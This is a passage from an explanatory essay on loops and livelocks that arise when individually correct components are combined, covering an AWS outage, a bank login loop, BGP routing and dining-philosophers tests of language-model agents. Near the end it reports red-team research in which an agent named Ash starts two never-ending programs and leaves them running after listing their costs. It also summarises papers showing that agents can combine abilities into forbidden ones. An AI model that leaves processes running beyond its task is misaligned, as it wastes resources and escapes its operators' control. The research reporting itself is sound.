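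Companies publish reports mainly about serious outages, and some of the reports in the sample were so vague that Huang and colleagues could only call a metastable failure plausible. Their figures show that the pattern recurs at large, competent companies, but they don't measure how often it occurs among failures in general. Brooker (2021), who blogs about distributed systems, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, hospitals and operations research.

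A customer service desk can fail in the same way without any software retries. Customers who hear nothing for a week write again or phone, and an employee has to open each duplicate to recognize it. This lengthens the wait, which leads more people to write again. Following up is useless to the customer in most loops, but in this one it also adds to the delay.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

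An AWS outage on October 19 and 20, 2025 involved both retries that add load and corrections that undo each other. The details come from AWS's own report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. All times are Pacific.

It began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. To reach it, a computer looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS updates these entries automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic, and three copies of a program called the DNS Enactor put the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent copies so that updates can continue if one of them fails. Late on October 19, two of them got in each other's way:

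1. An Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, as it always does before it starts. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. The check it had made at the start was long out of date.
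5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the address entry was left empty.

From 11:48 p.m., computers that looked up DynamoDB found no address. The Enactors could not repair the entry because the deletion had left their records in an inconsistent state that blocked every later plan. Engineers had to restore the DNS information by hand, which they had done by 2:25 a.m.

Checking a plan's age once, at the start, is enough if applying the plan takes little time. Deleting very old plans is safe if nothing is still using them. Both conditions held as long as updates ran quickly. The race was a latent defect, as AWS says, but a reviewer who examined a single Enactor running alone would have seen it check its plan, apply it and delete old plans correctly.

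EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, did not recover when DynamoDB came back. An EC2 management program keeps a "lease" on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases expired across the region. Existing virtual computers kept running, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones.

At 2:25 a.m. the management program began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the trigger was gone but the program's own retries kept the service down. AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the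 machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

Next, a backlog of network settings meant that new virtual computers started up before their network connections were ready. An automatic health check tested them too early, failed them and took them out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks, which set off an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failover off, and the healthy machines came back into service. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours after the original fault was fixed.

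Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, had to wait even longer. Redshift replaces the machines in a customer's cluster when their credentials expire. It started to replace them but couldn't get the new EC2 machines it needed. The clusters were stuck in a "modifying" state, unable to answer queries, and AWS restored the last of them on the morning of October 21.

For the first three hours, customers couldn't open a support case either. The AWS Support Center had moved to another region as designed, and it could run without the system that supplies account data if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid data instead, which the designers hadn't prepared for, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers.

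### A test for loops of this kind

A loop comes from the combination of components if each component passes its own review and redirecting any one handoff to an exit removes the loop. The locked-account loop has three handoffs.

| Handoff | Possible change | What happens to the customer with an old number |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant to identity check | Customers who have lost their number go to a branch instead | A clerk checks a passport and changes the number |
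| Identity check to settings | The check accepts a new scan of an identity document instead of a code | The account unlocks |
| Settings to assistant | Locked-out customers go to a team that can change numbers | An employee verifies the customer and changes the number |

Any of the three changes is enough. Each takes staff time or gives forgers new opportunities, and the test doesn't show which one the bank should choose.

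The requirement that each component pass its own review excludes ordinary bugs, such as the mobile chatbot in the CFPB study that kept asking which account the customer meant. The requirement about handoffs excludes pipelines that have no exit. If nobody at the bank has the authority to change a phone number, sending the customer to a clerk only replaces the loop with a dead end. This requirement also exposes overlapping loops, because if the customer is still going in circles after the handoff changes, there is at least one more loop.

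*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) applies similar reasoning to faults in software with many optional features. It defines a feature as part of the cause if switching that feature on or off means the fault is no longer certain to occur. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that they could end their simulated retry storm either by making the senders wait longer after each failure or by having the server answer new requests before retries.

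They also proved a related theorem about systems whose components each work toward a good state of their own and can all reach it together when conditions are favorable. If such a system has a metastable failure, it must contain a cycle in which each component can push the next one away from its good state, or at least hold it back. But a system can contain such a cycle for years without failing, because a failure also requires bad timing, as with Amazon's slow Enactor.

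The theorem doesn't apply directly to the locked-account loop, since an identity check has no good state that it gradually approaches. The argument there is simpler, because redirecting any one link to an exit breaks the loop. This is awkward for the bank, since the three teams responsible for the assistant, the check and the settings page can each correctly say that either of the other two could have fixed it.

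## When is it enough to check each part?

Checking each part separately is enough when the requirement is a *compositional property*, one that the whole is sure to have whenever each part has it. In the locked-account example, if no component ever prints a customer's balance on a public page, the bank's pipeline never does either. Being able to escape a loop is not compositional. All three components respond promptly and follow their rules, but the customer with the old number still never gets out of the loop, so the teams need to study the components together.

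### Never and eventually

A component can work properly only if its surroundings do, so its specification has two parts: an *assumption* about everything outside the component, and a *guarantee* that holds as long as the assumption does. Computer scientists call proofs that use such specifications *assume-guarantee reasoning*. A component can't enforce its assumption. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a keyboard. A program can't stop a user from pressing two keys at once, so its specification can only assume that the user won't, and it guarantees nothing if the user does. Likewise, the identity check assumes that a customer has a phone but can't supply one.

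Suppose two components work together, and each guarantees exactly what the other assumes about its surroundings. This alone doesn't prove that both guarantees hold, because the argument is circular, with each guarantee depending on the other. Abadi and Lamport showed with a small example that such circular reasoning is sometimes valid.

Suppose two devices are connected only to each other. Device 1 never sends a "1", assuming that it never receives a "2". Device 2 never sends a "2", assuming that it never receives a "1". Checking each device separately is enough to show that neither message is ever sent. If one device broke its guarantee first, it would do so while its assumption still held, which the separate checks rule out. This argument doesn't cover the case where both devices fail at the same instant. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) closes this gap by requiring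 that a guarantee can fail only after the assumption has failed.

With "eventually" in place of "never", device 1 must eventually send a "1" if it eventually receives a "2", and device 2 must eventually send a "2" if it eventually receives a "1". If each waits for the other to start, both stay silent forever. Neither violates its specification, because neither receives the message its specification assumes.

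The 1995 paper makes the same point with two one-line programs and two variables, c and d, that start at 0. One program keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. Together they meet the requirement that c and d always equal 0 but fail the requirement that both eventually equal 1. Abadi and Lamport call failures to reach 1 "sins of omission", which do not happen at any particular instant. Neither program is therefore the first to fail, so the argument that worked for "never" doesn't apply.

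The identity check and the settings page fit both patterns.

| | Identity check | Settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never opens the account to a thief, assuming that no thief's number is on file | Never puts a thief's number on file, assuming that the account is not open to a thief |
| Eventually | Eventually opens the account to its owner, assuming that the owner's current number is eventually on file | Eventually puts the owner's current number on file, assuming that the account is eventually open to the owner |

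Separate reviews can establish that the two components together keep thieves out, because the guarantees in the "never" row combine. The first component to let a thief in would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. Separate reviews can't establish that the components let owners in, because the guarantees in the "eventually" row don't combine. The customer with the old number goes around the loop while both components meet their specifications.

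Even the argument for the "never" row works only if no thief's number is on file at the start. It fails if the stranger who now has the customer's old number, which is still on file, is a thief.

The main theorem of the 1993 paper applies more widely than these examples suggest. Its main condition is that the assumptions are safety properties, and the guarantees may include liveness. For example, the settings page can guarantee to save a new number within a minute of a valid request, as long as it doesn't depend on another component eventually doing something. So a team reviewing a component should look hardest at what the component is waiting for.

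There are rules for liveness assumptions. According to Abadi and Lamport, an earlier rule by Pnueli needs an explicit induction step, and one by Stark needs extra statements that break the circle. Tsay later added similar rules for a widely used temporal logic. But *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* found that several established rules, including some that engineers had used on large systems, could not prove certain true statements about combined components, typically liveness properties. In practice, somebody has to work out which component goes first.

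### Sound workflows that get stuck together

The same problem arises between companies. In workflow research, a process is *sound* if every case can always still finish, no work is left over when it does, and every step can happen in some case. Van der Aalst's *Loosely Coupled Interorganizational Workflows* describes a customer who orders a product from a producer. The producer orders one part from each of two suppliers, tells the customer it has accepted the order, waits for both parts, assembles them, and sends the product and then an invoice.

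In the original design, both suppliers always deliver. Van der Aalst then changes one rule so that the second supplier skips the delivery if a part fails inspection. This is sensible, since nobody wants a defective part. The supplier's own workflow is still sound, because it finishes whether or not the part passes. But if the part fails, the producer waits for it forever, and the customer never receives the product even though their order was accepted.

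The producer's workflow is also sound on its own. Checking one company in isolation leaves out the messages between companies, so it implicitly assumes that every delivery arrives. The second supplier no longer meets this liveness assumption.

A combination can also be sound even though one of its parts is not, for example if a partner's messages keep that part from reaching its dead end. Van der Aalst therefore requires both the individual parts and the combination to be sound. With four companies, that means five checks, one for each company and one for a diagram that joins them all.

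The fifth check requires the companies to show each other how they work, which many would rather not do. In *The P2P Approach to Interorganizational Workflows*, Van der Aalst and Weske instead have the companies first agree on a public workflow and divide it among themselves. Each company then designs a private workflow that may add detail but has to remain a version of its public part. The second supplier could reorganize its inspections as it liked, but it couldn't silently drop a delivery. To allow that, the companies would have to add a "no delivery" message to the public workflow, and the producer would have to decide how to respond to it.

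### Three networks with no stable choice

The internet consists of thousands of independently run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which destinations they can reach and by which route. Each network chooses among the routes it receives according to its own policy, which may depend on price or contracts as well as distance.

*Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) gives an example with three networks trying to reach the same destination. Each has a direct link to it, but network 1 prefers to go through network 3, network 3 through network 2, and network 2 through network 1. None accepts a route through two others, so a neighbor's route is available only while that neighbor goes direct. Suppose networks 1 and 3 start out going direct, and network 2 goes through network 1.

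| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Direct | Through 1 | Direct |
| 1 | Network 1 switches to the route it prefers | Through 3 | Through 1 (broken) | Direct |
| 2 | Network 2 falls back | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |
| 3 | Network 3 switches to the route it prefers | Through 3 (broken) | Direct | Through 2 |
| 4 | Network 1 falls back | Direct | Direct | Through 2 |
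| 5 | Network 2 switches to the route it prefers | Direct | Through 1 | Through 2 (broken) |
| 6 | Network 3 falls back | Direct | Through 1 | Direct |

After six steps the networks are back where they started. Starting elsewhere wouldn't help, because no arrangement is stable. In a stable arrangement, each network would go direct exactly when its preferred neighbor didn't, so direct and indirect networks would have to alternate around the triangle, which is impossible with three. The networks are in a livelock even though each one improves its own route at every opportunity.

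In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002), Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong showed that a simplified BGP never settles in BAD GADGET, their version with a fourth network. They also found a set of policies that works until a single link fails, after which no stable arrangement exists. Deciding whether a given set of policies has a stable arrangement is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

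This can happen without a mistake by a network operator. In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), Griffin and Wilfong stressed that well-configured local policies could still produce global anomalies. At the time, they knew of no real routing trouble caused by such a conflict between policies.

One reason may be the way networks do business. A *customer* network pays a *provider* to carry its traffic, while two *peers* carry each other's traffic under a mutual arrangement. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, used these relationships to write guidelines for routing policy. Lecture slides from Princeton University list three conditions that together guarantee a single stable outcome:

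- A network does not pass on routes it learned from a peer or provider to another peer or provider.
- A network prefers routes through its customers to routes through peers and providers.
- No network is its own provider, even indirectly. If A buys from B and B buys from C, then C doesn't buy from A.

Each network can follow the conditions on which routes to pass on and which to prefer without consulting the others. The condition on providers, as Feamster and colleagues point out, concerns the whole internet. In the triangle, suppose each network prefers its neighbor's route because that neighbor is a paying customer. Then network 3 is a customer of network 1, network 2 is a customer of network 3, and network 1 is a customer of network 2. Every network follows both local rules, yet the routes never settle because the customer relationships form a circle, which the condition on providers rules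 out.

So local rules are enough here only because the networks already form a hierarchy. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* attributes the general stability of internet routing to common business practices, which tend to satisfy all three conditions. It adds that the conditions may be too restrictive for providers that want to offer customized routes. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001, when the network AboveNet lost its connection to PSINet's customers and bought access to them from Verio, which already peered with PSINet. Gao and Rexford's conditions would also have required Verio to change how it ranked routes to AboveNet's own destinations.

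Feamster and colleagues studied what would happen without the hierarchy if networks could rank routes independently and hide them from any other network. They proved that stability would then essentially require every network to rank routes by length, leaving operators nominally independent but with little to decide.

### Two theorems about forbidden results

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict the positive result about safety properties. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two agents may be able to do a forbidden thing together even if neither can do it alone. The example has three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule: anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can get f, which is forbidden. One agent has u₁ and the other has u₂, so they can get f only by working together. For instance, one agent might be able to read medical records and the other to post on a public website.

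The proof takes a few lines, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known the phenomenon. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents and work out how to check for it. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include some minimal dangerous set, so an inspector could list those sets once and compare every new group with the list. Making the list is very slow in the worst case. In recorded runs of agents with several tools, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once. That figure does not measure how often the combination is harmful.

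*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes agents that pass messages. A sender with the number k sends k to its partner and stops. A receiver with the number k runs a dangerous program if it gets the message k, and otherwise stops. Tested alone, every sender is safe because it runs no program, and every receiver is safe because no message arrives. A sender and receiver paired together are dangerous exactly when their numbers match.

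So no list of approved agents can be right about every pair. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are a safe pair, so both belong on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also a safe pair, so they belong on it too. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 are both on the list, and they are a dangerous pair. An inspector could approve pairs one by one, but ten thousand agents form about fifty million pairs.

These results are consistent with Abadi and Lamport's theorem because they use a weaker meaning of "safe". A receiver is safe in isolation in the sense that it never runs the dangerous program as long as it never gets its number. To combine this guarantee with the sender's, the theorem requires the sender to guarantee that it never sends that number. Sender 1 doesn't guarantee this to receiver 1, so a reviewer who required the guarantee would reject sender 1. Similarly, Spera's agent with u₁ is safe as long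 as nobody supplies u₂, but the other agent's specification doesn't prevent it from supplying u₂.

A review has to record what a component's safety depends on, not just that the component passed its tests. If the review records that an agent is safe as long as nobody sends it the number 1, a reviewer can check whether any other agent could send it a 1.

Both theorems concern agents that together reach things that should stay out of reach, and neither is about loops. The customer with the old number has the opposite problem and can't reach something that should be reachable. In Spera's notation, a current number on file makes an open account reachable, and an open account makes a current number reachable. A customer who starts without either one can't get them by applying these two rules, however many times they are applied.

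### Fairness and privacy

Other desirable properties also differ in whether checking each part is enough. The main definition of fairness in *Fairness Under Composition* (Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, 2018) requires a program to treat people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter for the task. The paper shows that programs can each meet this definition and still produce an unfair result together.

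Suppose, for example, that a web page has room for one ad. An employer bids to show a job ad to half of all qualified people, whether or not they have just had a child. A stroller maker bids for 80 percent of new parents and 10 percent of everyone else, and outbids the employer whenever both bid. Both bidders are fair by this definition, since new parents differ from others in their need for a stroller. But qualified new parents see the job ad 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of the time, while other qualified people see it 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent of the time. Inspecting the employer's bids alone would not reveal the cause.

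Dwork and Ilvento also showed that parts that look unfair can make up a fair system. As with the workflows, a check of the parts can pass a bad system or fail a good one.

Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent, combines much better. It limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. A method has privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. If an agency publishes two such statistics, each with its own random noise, the factors multiply and the exponents add:

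e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2

Ten statistics have a total loss of at most 1, which is a factor of about 2.7. Each release weakens the protection, but the agency can calculate in advance by how much, without knowing how the other statistics work.

The difference is that the employer's ad reaches people fairly only if no other advertiser treats the same people differently, while the guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else anyone publishes or knows. Someone still has to add up the privacy loss across releases, because a thousand releases at 0.1 each would raise the limit to e^100, which is too high to protect anyone. Agencies therefore set a privacy budget, and each release uses up part of it.

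### A number that has to fall

A budget of a similar kind can rule out loops. Give every component in the pipeline a whole number, zero or higher, and publish the list. Then require two things of each component:

1. It may hand a case only to a component with a lower number.
2. Within a fixed time, it must either settle the case or hand it on.

Each handoff goes to a component with a lower number, so a case that starts at a component numbered 5 can go through at most five handoffs and can't loop. The time limit also keeps it from getting stuck. A component numbered 0 has nowhere to send a case, so it must be an exit. The numbers must be whole because fractions could keep decreasing forever, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on.

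Each team can check its own component using only the published list. It doesn't need to know how the other components work or trust that they will eventually send something back. The method avoids the trap of the two silent devices because each component can guarantee to "settle the case or pass it down within an hour" without waiting for another. The numbers fall each time a case is passed down, which gives the reasoning the order that the circular argument lacked.

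Griffin and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to show that routing by cost is stable. Suppose every link has a positive cost and no network prefers a more expensive route. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of the three direct links in the triangle, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the cost for each network of reaching its preferred neighbor. The three preferences would require:

r₁ + c₃ ≤ c₁

r₂ + c₁ ≤ c₂

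r₃ + c₂ ≤ c₃

Adding the three lines and canceling the direct links leaves r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≤ 0, which is impossible if every cost is positive. So the networks can't have those preferences if they choose by cost.

The locked-account example fails in the same way. Call the numbers of the assistant, the identity check and the settings page a, b and c. The assistant sends customers to the identity check, so a must be greater than b. The identity check sends those without their old phone to settings, so b must be greater than c. Settings sends locked-out customers to the assistant, so c must be greater than a. Together,

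a > b > c > a,

and no number is greater than itself. However the bank assigns the numbers, at least one handoff will break the rule.

Which handoff breaks the rule depends on the numbers. If the assistant has 3, the identity check 2 and settings 1, the settings team breaks it by sending customers from 1 up to 3, back to the assistant. If settings has 3, the assistant 2 and the identity check 1, the identity check team breaks it by sending customers on to settings. The list therefore determines which team must change its handoff or ask for new numbers.

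Suppose the bank chooses the first list and the settings team sends locked-out customers to employees who can change a phone number.

| Component | Number | Hands cases to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3 | Identity check (2) |
| Identity check | 2 | Settings (1) |
| Settings | 1 | Employees who can change numbers (0) |
| Employees who can change numbers | 0 | Nobody; they settle the case |

Any pipeline with a fixed set of handoffs and no loops can have such a list. Numbering each component by the most handoffs a case could still go through after reaching it produces one. The rule therefore doesn't forbid any loop-free arrangement.

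It does forbid some useful loops, such as the one that lets customers who mistype their code ask for another. The bank can keep that loop if the number also counts the attempts left, so that it falls with every new code. But the bank then has to keep the number with the case from one conversation to the next. If the number resets in every conversation, like the count of requests for a human in the Rho-Bank example, the customer can repeat the loop forever while the number appears to fall.

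A limit on handoffs is not enough by itself, because it can end a loop without solving the user's problem. Every packet of data on the internet carries a number that each router lowers by one, and a router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. This protects the network from endless loops, but the packet doesn't arrive. Similarly, a bank that hung up on customers after their tenth transfer would end the loop but leave their accounts locked.

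The list also has to cover every component a case can reach. The websites that shut out Mark, the father who lost his Google account, sent their codes to a phone number and an email address that another company had switched off. Each website could have numbered its own pages correctly and still sent him to an inbox he couldn't open.

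## What changes when the parts are language models?

A bank can number its components only if it knows where each one sends cases. When the components follow fixed rules, the bank can look this up. A language model picks the next step by interpreting what the customer has written, so the bank knows the possible next steps but not which one the model will pick.

Suppose the bank in the locked-account example replaces all three components with *agents*, language models that can take actions such as looking up an account or passing on a case. The agents get the old rules as written instructions. When the identity agent hands a customer over, it can now attach a note in ordinary language. If the note is "Has lost the phone number on file and is locked out", the settings agent would know that its usual advice won't work. It would send the customer around again if the note were only "Needs to change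 phone number". Both notes make sense, so no software will reject the second one. A form with a required "Can the customer log in?" field would have caught the omission.

The agents' behavior also varies from one run to the next. The assistant might occasionally send a locked-out customer to a branch, which would give the loop a rare exit. But a pipeline that usually works can also send an occasional customer into a loop. If this happens to 1 locked-out customer in 200, a tester who tries the case 50 times has a 78 percent chance (0.995^50) of never seeing it.

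On the other hand, a language model can detect a loop. A fixed rule treats a customer's tenth visit like the first, but an agent with access to the earlier messages may detect that its advice has failed and try something else. Most of the evidence on the net effect comes from programming tasks, debates and games rather than customer service.

### What goes wrong when agents work together

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Expert annotators read 150 transcripts of agents working together on tasks such as programming and sorted the failures into 14 types. To check the definitions, several annotators labeled the same transcripts separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then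 applied the definitions to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems.

Poor specification of the system accounts for 37 percent of failures in the paper's first version, from March 2025, and 44 percent in the October 2025 revision, which calls the same group "system design issues". In the revision, the most common of the 14 failure types is needless repetition of completed steps, at 15.7 percent. Agents that didn't recognize when to stop account for another 12.4 percent.

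These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often a run gets stuck. An agent may also redo a search and then carry on, so a repeated step isn't always a loop. But an agent that keeps repeating steps and doesn't recognize when to stop will stay in a livelock until something else stops it.

Bug reports show a different pattern. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 385 faults from the bug reports and fixes of 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28 percent) and changes in outside software packages (22 percent). Only 38 faults involved how agents schedule steps, delegate tasks and decide when to stop.

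Part of the difference probably comes from how Shah and colleagues selected reports. They included only reports that developers had closed, and they excluded problems that nobody could reproduce. A loop that appears in one run out of 200 could easily be excluded as irreproducible.

The researchers also asked 145 developers what was missing from the list of faults. Several described problems between agents, including circular task dependencies, where each agent needs another's result before it can finish. One had seen workflows "get stuck waiting for human approval" because the software failed to trigger the next step. The handoff to a person, which should have been a way out, became another place to get stuck. Another described agents that kept calling outside services after solving the task, until they hit a usage limit. The survey didn't measure how often these problems happen.

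In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues classify communication failures in debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and try again. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks and studied 3,211 that lasted more than one round and still ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9 percent of these, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, for example by ignoring a correction. In 83.4 percent, they went wrong in reaching agreement, often by agreeing too early.

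Successful debates contained many mistakes too. Pitre and colleagues found at least one in 91.2 percent of a sample of 500, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The largest difference was that the agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60 percent of the failed debates and 8 percent of the successful ones.

The same thing could keep a locked-out customer in a loop. If the first agent describes the case as a change of phone number and every later agent accepts that description, sending the customer through again won't help. Judging by these debates, adding agents won't help either, because going from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Better information did help, as access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Pitre and colleagues used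 open-weight models, some quite small, so stronger models may recover from mistakes more often.

### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests when agents can share resources by giving them the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle about deadlock that dates to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain, and each waits for the neighbor on the right to put one down.

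Each philosopher was a separate copy of the same language model. At every step it could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down whatever it held, or wait. A run counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and nobody held two, or if 30 steps passed before everyone had eaten enough.

When all five philosophers acted at once without discussion, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent, Grok 4.1 in 70 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 percent. Philosophers that chose their moves at random deadlocked in only 13 percent, although with so few runs the gap between them and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trace the problem to symmetry. Five copies of one model have the same instructions and see the same situation, so they all make the same sensible move at the same moment, while philosophers choosing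 at random are less likely to all move alike.

When the philosophers took turns, which removes the symmetry, three of the five models never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 percent of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25 percent. Claude's philosophers spent about 36 percent of their moves waiting and held their forks until time ran out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often, under different conditions, with all philosophers again acting at the same time.

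| Change | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of discussion before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of discussion | 0% |
| Five rounds of discussion | 5% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbors will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes before grabbing | 0% |
| Even-numbered philosophers start with the right fork, odd-numbered ones with the left | 0% |
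| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

In a single round of discussion, the philosophers all announce their plans at the same time. They can see that the plans clash, but they have no chance to agree on who should change. With three rounds, one can offer to wait and the others can take this into account. The philosophers followed their announced plans about 76 percent of the time. Memory made no measurable difference, presumably because a record of past moves doesn't determine who should give way.

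The even-odd rule works without any discussion. When an even-numbered philosopher and an odd-numbered neighbor want the same fork first, the one who misses out has to wait empty-handed, so the five can never end up with one fork each. This rule also produced the most meals of all the changes tested with five philosophers. Three rounds of discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model.

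The result with ten philosophers is harder to interpret. A deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely at a bigger table. If each philosopher tossed a coin to choose a side, all five would choose the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16, and all ten with probability 1 in 512. Hasan and BusiReddyGari offer a similar explanation, and the random philosophers' deadlock rate also fell, from 13 percent to zero. But the explanation works only if the agents' choices vary. Ten agents that always start with the left fork will deadlock, just as five would. So the result is no reason to add agents to a customer service pipeline, where loops come from the instructions rather than from coincidence.

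Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines the outcome. Their evidence is convincing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although with 20 runs per condition, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent. They tried most of the changes on that model alone. Under identical conditions, the five models ranged from 25 to 90 percent, so although the protocol can have a very large effect, it is not the only factor.

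Agents that edit a shared document can get into a livelock when nothing determines whose edit comes first. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a design in which agents change a single live copy and receive a notice whenever another agent's change affects their work. One agent revises its part to fit the other's change, the other gets a notice and revises its part, and neither ever has a stable version to work from. This can happen even though the notices give both agents all the information they need about each other's edits.

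### Newer models at the same table

A few months later, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. This time the philosophers took turns in a random order for five rounds. They scored each run mainly on whether it avoided deadlock, adding a smaller bonus for meals and deducting points for unequal meals and idle moves.

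| Model | Runs that deadlocked | Average meals per run, all philosophers together | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |

The two tests don't show a clear trend. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when its philosophers took turns, while GPT-5.4 deadlocked in about half its runs. Claude's deadlock rate fell from 60 percent to 10 percent. The tests used different rules, turn orders and definitions of deadlock, so neither change can be attributed to the models alone. Even newer models have come out since, and they may do better.

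Mistral-Small's score was close to the best, although its philosophers didn't eat a single meal in any run. They avoided deadlock in 83 percent of runs, and the scoring gives much more weight to avoiding deadlock, a safety property, than to making progress. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they freeze or break a rule could make the same mistake, because agents can be busy all day without settling a case.

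Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to increase this score. After training, it ate 0.2 meals per run, down from 0.5, and deadlocked slightly more often. They did only one training run and did not test whether the scoring caused the result.

### Agents that kept replying to each other

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real but very small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an agent named Claudius. In the second phase of the experiment, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. The two discussed business in a chat channel. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been talking all night and had drifted into "eternal transcendence".

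In one excerpt, which mentions a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius answers with an "ultimate final confirmation". Both messages read like attempts to end the conversation, but each gave the other agent something to reply to. Heddaya's two vacation responders had the same problem in 1985. Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly talks with "more aggressive prompting", meaning firmer instructions. It doesn't report how many nights were affected or what the conversations cost.

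Recorded loops can be misleading. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, chat accounts and their own file storage. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and the owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose. They first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable, and stopped. Next they asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two small programs that would run forever, and reported the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly listed the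 problems, including wasted resources, but left the two programs running.

In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began comparing notes with it. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't step in. Flux sorted out the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

In the fourth attempt, which succeeded, a researcher told both agents to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That is a polite way to keep a conversation going, but if both agents do it, neither can ever finish. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or fewer than 7,000 a day. At that rate, an alarm for unusually high spending might never have gone off. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), most agents work in loops of some kind, so what matters is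 whether an effective limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the loop.

### Would better models be enough?

Better models would probably help. In the experiments with Ash and Flux, agents sometimes recognized a loop and ended it. A capable assistant at the bank could ask the customer what had already failed, pass on an accurate note, and notice that a customer who couldn't log in couldn't use the settings page. Even if it couldn't unlock the account, it could tell the customer plainly that the online process wouldn't work and why. If the bank treated that answer as a final refusal, it would count as an exit.

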